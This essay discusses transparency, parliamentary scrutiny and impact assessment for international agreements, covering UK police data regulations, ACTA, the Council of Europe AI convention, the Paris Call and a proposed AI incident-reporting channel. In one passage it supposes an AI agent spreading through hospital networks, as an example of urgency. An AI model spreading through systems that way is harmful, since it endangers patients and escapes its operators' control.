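The European Parliament's power of consent applies only to binding agreements, and the EU treaties entitle it to information at every stage of those. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs the Council's approval before it signs a non-binding agreement, which protects the member governments' role but not Parliament's. AI companies don't need anyone's approval to sign a contract with each other in any of these places.

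### The House of Lords debate on police data

In February 2026 the Lords considered whether ministers should have to publish a privacy assessment before implementing an agreement to share police data. The government's Crime and Policing Bill gave ministers power to do this through regulations. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that they first assess whether the sharing is necessary and proportionate, how it protects people's rights, and how much data it involves. He also wanted annual reports and a vote in both Houses on each set of regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

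He argued that a recent change to British data law had increased the need. A country receiving British data used to need protections "essentially equivalent" to Britain's, but now they need only be "not materially lower". The Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies of Gower, supported the principle of the assessment but thought a separate annual report might be unnecessary.

Lord Katz replied for the government that the assessment would duplicate existing checks. Data protection law already requires an assessment of high-risk processing, ministers must consult the privacy regulator, and the treaty goes to Parliament with a memorandum covering human rights. He added that publication could expose weaknesses to criminals, and that foreign partners might become less willing to negotiate.

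This answer is partly convincing, because two assessments of the same question would waste time and partners may well dislike having data volumes published. But the existing assessments of data processing needn't be public, and the amendment didn't ask ministers to describe weak points in police computers. Lord Clement-Jones also replied that the regulator can only apply the law as Parliament has changed it.

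He withdrew the amendment, saying he would return to the subject. The Lords made 532 amendments to the bill before finishing with it on 25 March (House of Commons Library, 2026), but the resulting law contains no assessment duty. Section 243 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since the act passed. Before making regulations under it, the Home Secretary must consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers, but no one else. The regulations may override almost any restriction on sharing information, except certain bans in surveillance law. They take effect unless either House votes to annul them, and the Commons has apparently not annulled any regulations since 1979.

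The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that ministers need this power to avoid delay and to update the rules as technology changes. The government expects the regulations to set technical requirements, such as which technology to use and how quickly to share data. In the Prüm system, a technical requirement of this kind determined how often the police would suspect the wrong person. Under the British arrangement, Parliament can examine the treaty but has much less control over the details that could cause harm. This could also matter for AI, because section 243 covers sharing information to prevent crimes and threats to public security. If Britain joined a treaty on reporting AI-assisted attacks to foreign police forces, ministers could probably implement it through such regulations.

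### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) is the best-known side agreement to fail after secret talks. The United States, Japan, the EU and eight other participants negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, outside the WTO and the UN's intellectual property agency. They wanted stricter enforcement against counterfeit goods and copyright infringement. The public learned about the drafts mostly from leaks, and the American trade office refused requests for documents, citing national security.

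In March 2010 the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 for more openness in the negotiations on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), and the negotiators published a draft in April. The EU and 22 of its members signed the finished agreement in January 2012. Large protests followed, especially in Poland, and that July the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

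Opponents say the leaks and protests got the worst rules removed. A footnote in the April 2010 draft suggested that internet companies could cut off customers who repeatedly infringe copyright. This was dropped from the final text after the draft became public, but the published versions don't show why. European negotiators had their own reasons to resist rules that went beyond EU law, and might have removed it even if the talks had stayed secret.

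The agreement's supporters fairly pointed out that trade negotiators usually keep drafts confidential so that they can make concessions, and that some protesters attacked provisions no longer in the text. But secrecy had made those errors more likely, since people had learned about the agreement from old leaks. The negotiators also lost more than two years' work when a parliament they had barely involved vetoed the agreement. Governments should consider this risk when planning an AI agreement that will need parliamentary approval.

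### Who was in the room for the AI convention

The Council of Europe consulted more widely before it began drafting its AI convention. In 2021, an earlier committee studying whether a treaty was feasible asked governments, companies, academics and civil society for their views. But in January 2023, the drafting committee moved the detailed work to a group of states that might join the treaty. Press reports said the American delegation had requested this. Civil society organisations couldn't hear governments negotiate the wording, though they could still attend the full committee and comment on published drafts.

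Critics claim that this helped the United States and its allies weaken the rules for companies. The drafts do show that these rules became weaker. Early versions treated public bodies and private companies alike, a December 2023 draft listed several options, and the final convention lets each government choose how to deal with companies that don't work for the state. In early 2024, dozens of organisations publicly called for equal treatment, but the governments didn't accept it.

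Seats in the drafting group probably would not have changed this. The American government wanted flexibility over private companies, and the other states wanted an American signature. The exemption for national defence follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes that subject from its work, and was not caused by closed drafting. Closed drafting did deprive the public of a record of which government asked for what, and why the others agreed. Voters and members of parliament need that record to decide whom to hold responsible.

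### What consultation preceded the Paris Call

No government or company seems to have published a draft of the Paris Call, an impact assessment of it, or an invitation to comment. On 6 November, three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry. ABC Color reported that civil society representatives also took part.

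The final text refers to the results of "today's discussions", but the Élysée posted it at 8.35 that evening, so some signatories must have worked on it beforehand, and their lawyers had surely read it. Stanciuc reports that LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, was among the research groups that supported it. Consulting invited experts in this way can improve a text a good deal, but it gives no chance to comment to a hospital, a small developer or a government that wasn't invited. In a few weeks of public comment, someone would probably have pointed out that the wording on "national authorities" doesn't fit the EU.

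The damage is small so far, because the signatories could still consult the public on the common framework, which will contain the important definitions and test methods.

### Whether impact assessments improve decisions

The case for assessment would be much weaker if assessments didn't change anything, and the evidence is mixed.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Impact Assessments in the EU Institutions* (2010) that assessments had helped improve the Commission's proposals. It also found that Parliament and the Council rarely assessed their own amendments, so the law they adopted could differ a lot from the proposal the Commission had assessed. Assessing only the first draft of a side agreement is therefore not enough.

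Richard Morgenstern's *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) describes twelve American environmental rules, written up mostly by people who had worked on them or knew them well. All twelve analyses led to some improvement in the rule. An analysis of lead in petrol, for example, supported a faster reduction because it found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. But these were selected cases, and an analysis that had been ignored was unlikely to be included.

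Broader studies are less encouraging. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the American evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and found little sign of a large general effect, partly because many analyses were poor. In *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), Claire Dunlop and colleagues examined 31 British and EU cases. Officials used assessments for several purposes, in some cases only to satisfy a formal requirement.

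Even a serious assessment can be wrong. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared forecasts with later costs for more than two dozen rules and found that the forecasts of total cost were usually too high. Germany's estimate for Prüm was too low. People who will have to pay for a rule may well overestimate its cost, and its promoters may well underestimate it, so it helps to have estimates from both.

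The OECD's figures mainly measure what governments require. Its *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025* reports that 82% of member countries require systematic consultation on new regulations, but only 33% give direct feedback to those who respond. Only about 30% must systematically consider effects on other countries. This is discouraging for side agreements, because their members have the least reason to examine effects on outsiders.

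None of these studies could compare similar rules that governments had randomly chosen to assess or not assess. Officials also tend to spend more effort assessing controversial rules, which makes comparisons difficult. An assessment is unlikely to stop a bad agreement that governments really want, but it can fairly cheaply find a factual mistake that nobody has an interest in keeping, as the workshop on Prüm's costs did.

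### The case for skipping the checks

Urgency is the most persuasive reason to skip impact assessment and public scrutiny. A full EU assessment, with its twelve-week public consultation, can easily take a year. Open models are only a few months behind the frontier, so a rule could take effect after anyone can download a model as capable as the one it was meant to restrain. If governments know that an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks, they should warn one another immediately and assess the impact afterwards.

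This justifies an emergency channel much better than a permanent agreement. Officials also tend to call their proposals urgent. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it considered urgent, for which it had shortened or skipped the usual steps. A side agreement could prevent some of this by defining an emergency, for example as an attack still in progress or a known flaw that attackers could use within weeks.

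Secrecy about unrepaired vulnerabilities is necessary because a public report would show attackers how to exploit them. The same argument doesn't apply to the agreement's text, since a deadline, a list of members and a rule on personal data are of very little use to an attacker. Some annexes may need protection, such as those listing the exact signals that trigger an alert, because criminals could learn to avoid those signals.

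Defenders are also right that a government can legally correct a non-binding text without asking its parliament or waiting for ratification. In practice, correction becomes harder once companies have built software around a definition and other countries have copied it. The Prüm states, for instance, wouldn't reopen their system. Somebody must also know about the error and want to correct it, and an agreement's own members may be embarrassed to look for errors.

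### Whether the checks can come later

Governments often promise to scrutinize rules after adopting them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They asked for comments afterwards on many of these rules but didn't always respond. This suggests that a promise to consider comments later is more useful if it comes with a deadline.

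Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent. An expiry date worked better in Britain, where Parliament took four days in July 2014 to pass an emergency law on keeping communications data. The law was to expire at the end of 2016 and required an independent review. The reviewer, David Anderson, had security clearance and studied classified material. His 2015 public report made 124 recommendations, many of which influenced the law that replaced the emergency one.

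The British case suggests that an expiry date works best when someone has to publish new evidence before the vote on renewal. It also supports using a security-cleared reviewer, but Anderson reviewed only one country's powers. A reviewer for twelve states would need all of them to grant access, and intelligence agencies usually refuse to share a partner's information without that partner's permission. Members would have to give this permission in the agreement itself. They should also let the reviewer publish conclusions without their approval, apart from details that would expose a flaw or a source.

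Delayed publication suits incident reports. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI agreement could use a similar period, with extensions for fixes that take longer. Delay works poorly for the agreement's text, because the public would not see the rules until after officials had begun to apply them.

A full assessment before any merger would protect the states that are about to receive the rules. It would come late for the founders, but it could use real data on costs and false alarms. By then, however, states may find it hard to refuse. Cameron's *Committee report warns that police cooperation between the UK and EU* describes how the EU, when it was revising the Prüm system, could suspend existing cooperation if Britain didn't accept substantial changes. A House of Commons committee asked for a full impact assessment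 before any decision. An assessment in those circumstances can show a government what it is accepting, but hardly gives it a free choice. The founders of an AI agreement could make the choice freer by promising that outsiders who reject the merger will keep receiving urgent warnings.

### Questions for an incident-sharing channel

For the twelve states with the 72-hour rule, an assessment might ask the following.

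| Question | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| What would reporting cost a large developer and a small one? | Cost ranges, without any company's accounts |
| How many past incidents would the definition have caught, and how many harmless events? | Results of a trial on old cases, without names |
| Which personal data would the reports contain? | The types of data, who may see them and for how long |
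| Would the laws in the EU, California and New York already produce the same warnings in time? | The whole comparison |
| Could a member use an unrepaired flaw for its own hacking? | The ban and the penalties, but little about members' abilities |
| How well do members protect the reports from theft? | A general rating, with weaknesses going only to the reviewer |
| Which outsiders would get a warning, and when? | The whole rule |

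The hardest thing to estimate is how much harm the channel would prevent, but assessors can calculate how much it would have to prevent to cover its cost. If the channel costs its members and their companies €30 million a year, and a serious incident causes €600 million of damage, it has to prevent one such incident every twenty years. If members expect two incidents a year, that is one in forty.

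These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. The calculation still helps because people who disagree about the risks of AI can argue over whether one in forty is plausible. They should count only incidents that existing laws and informal phone calls between companies would not have prevented, which could make the required share much harder to reach. They should also subtract the damage from leaked reports. If a stolen report led to one €600 million attack in twenty years, the channel would have to prevent two incidents in that time to break even.

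Most of this can be public, and a trial on old incidents would take perhaps two or three months. The members could run the emergency channel during the trial, with no personal data in the reports, and decide on the permanent rules after seeing the results.
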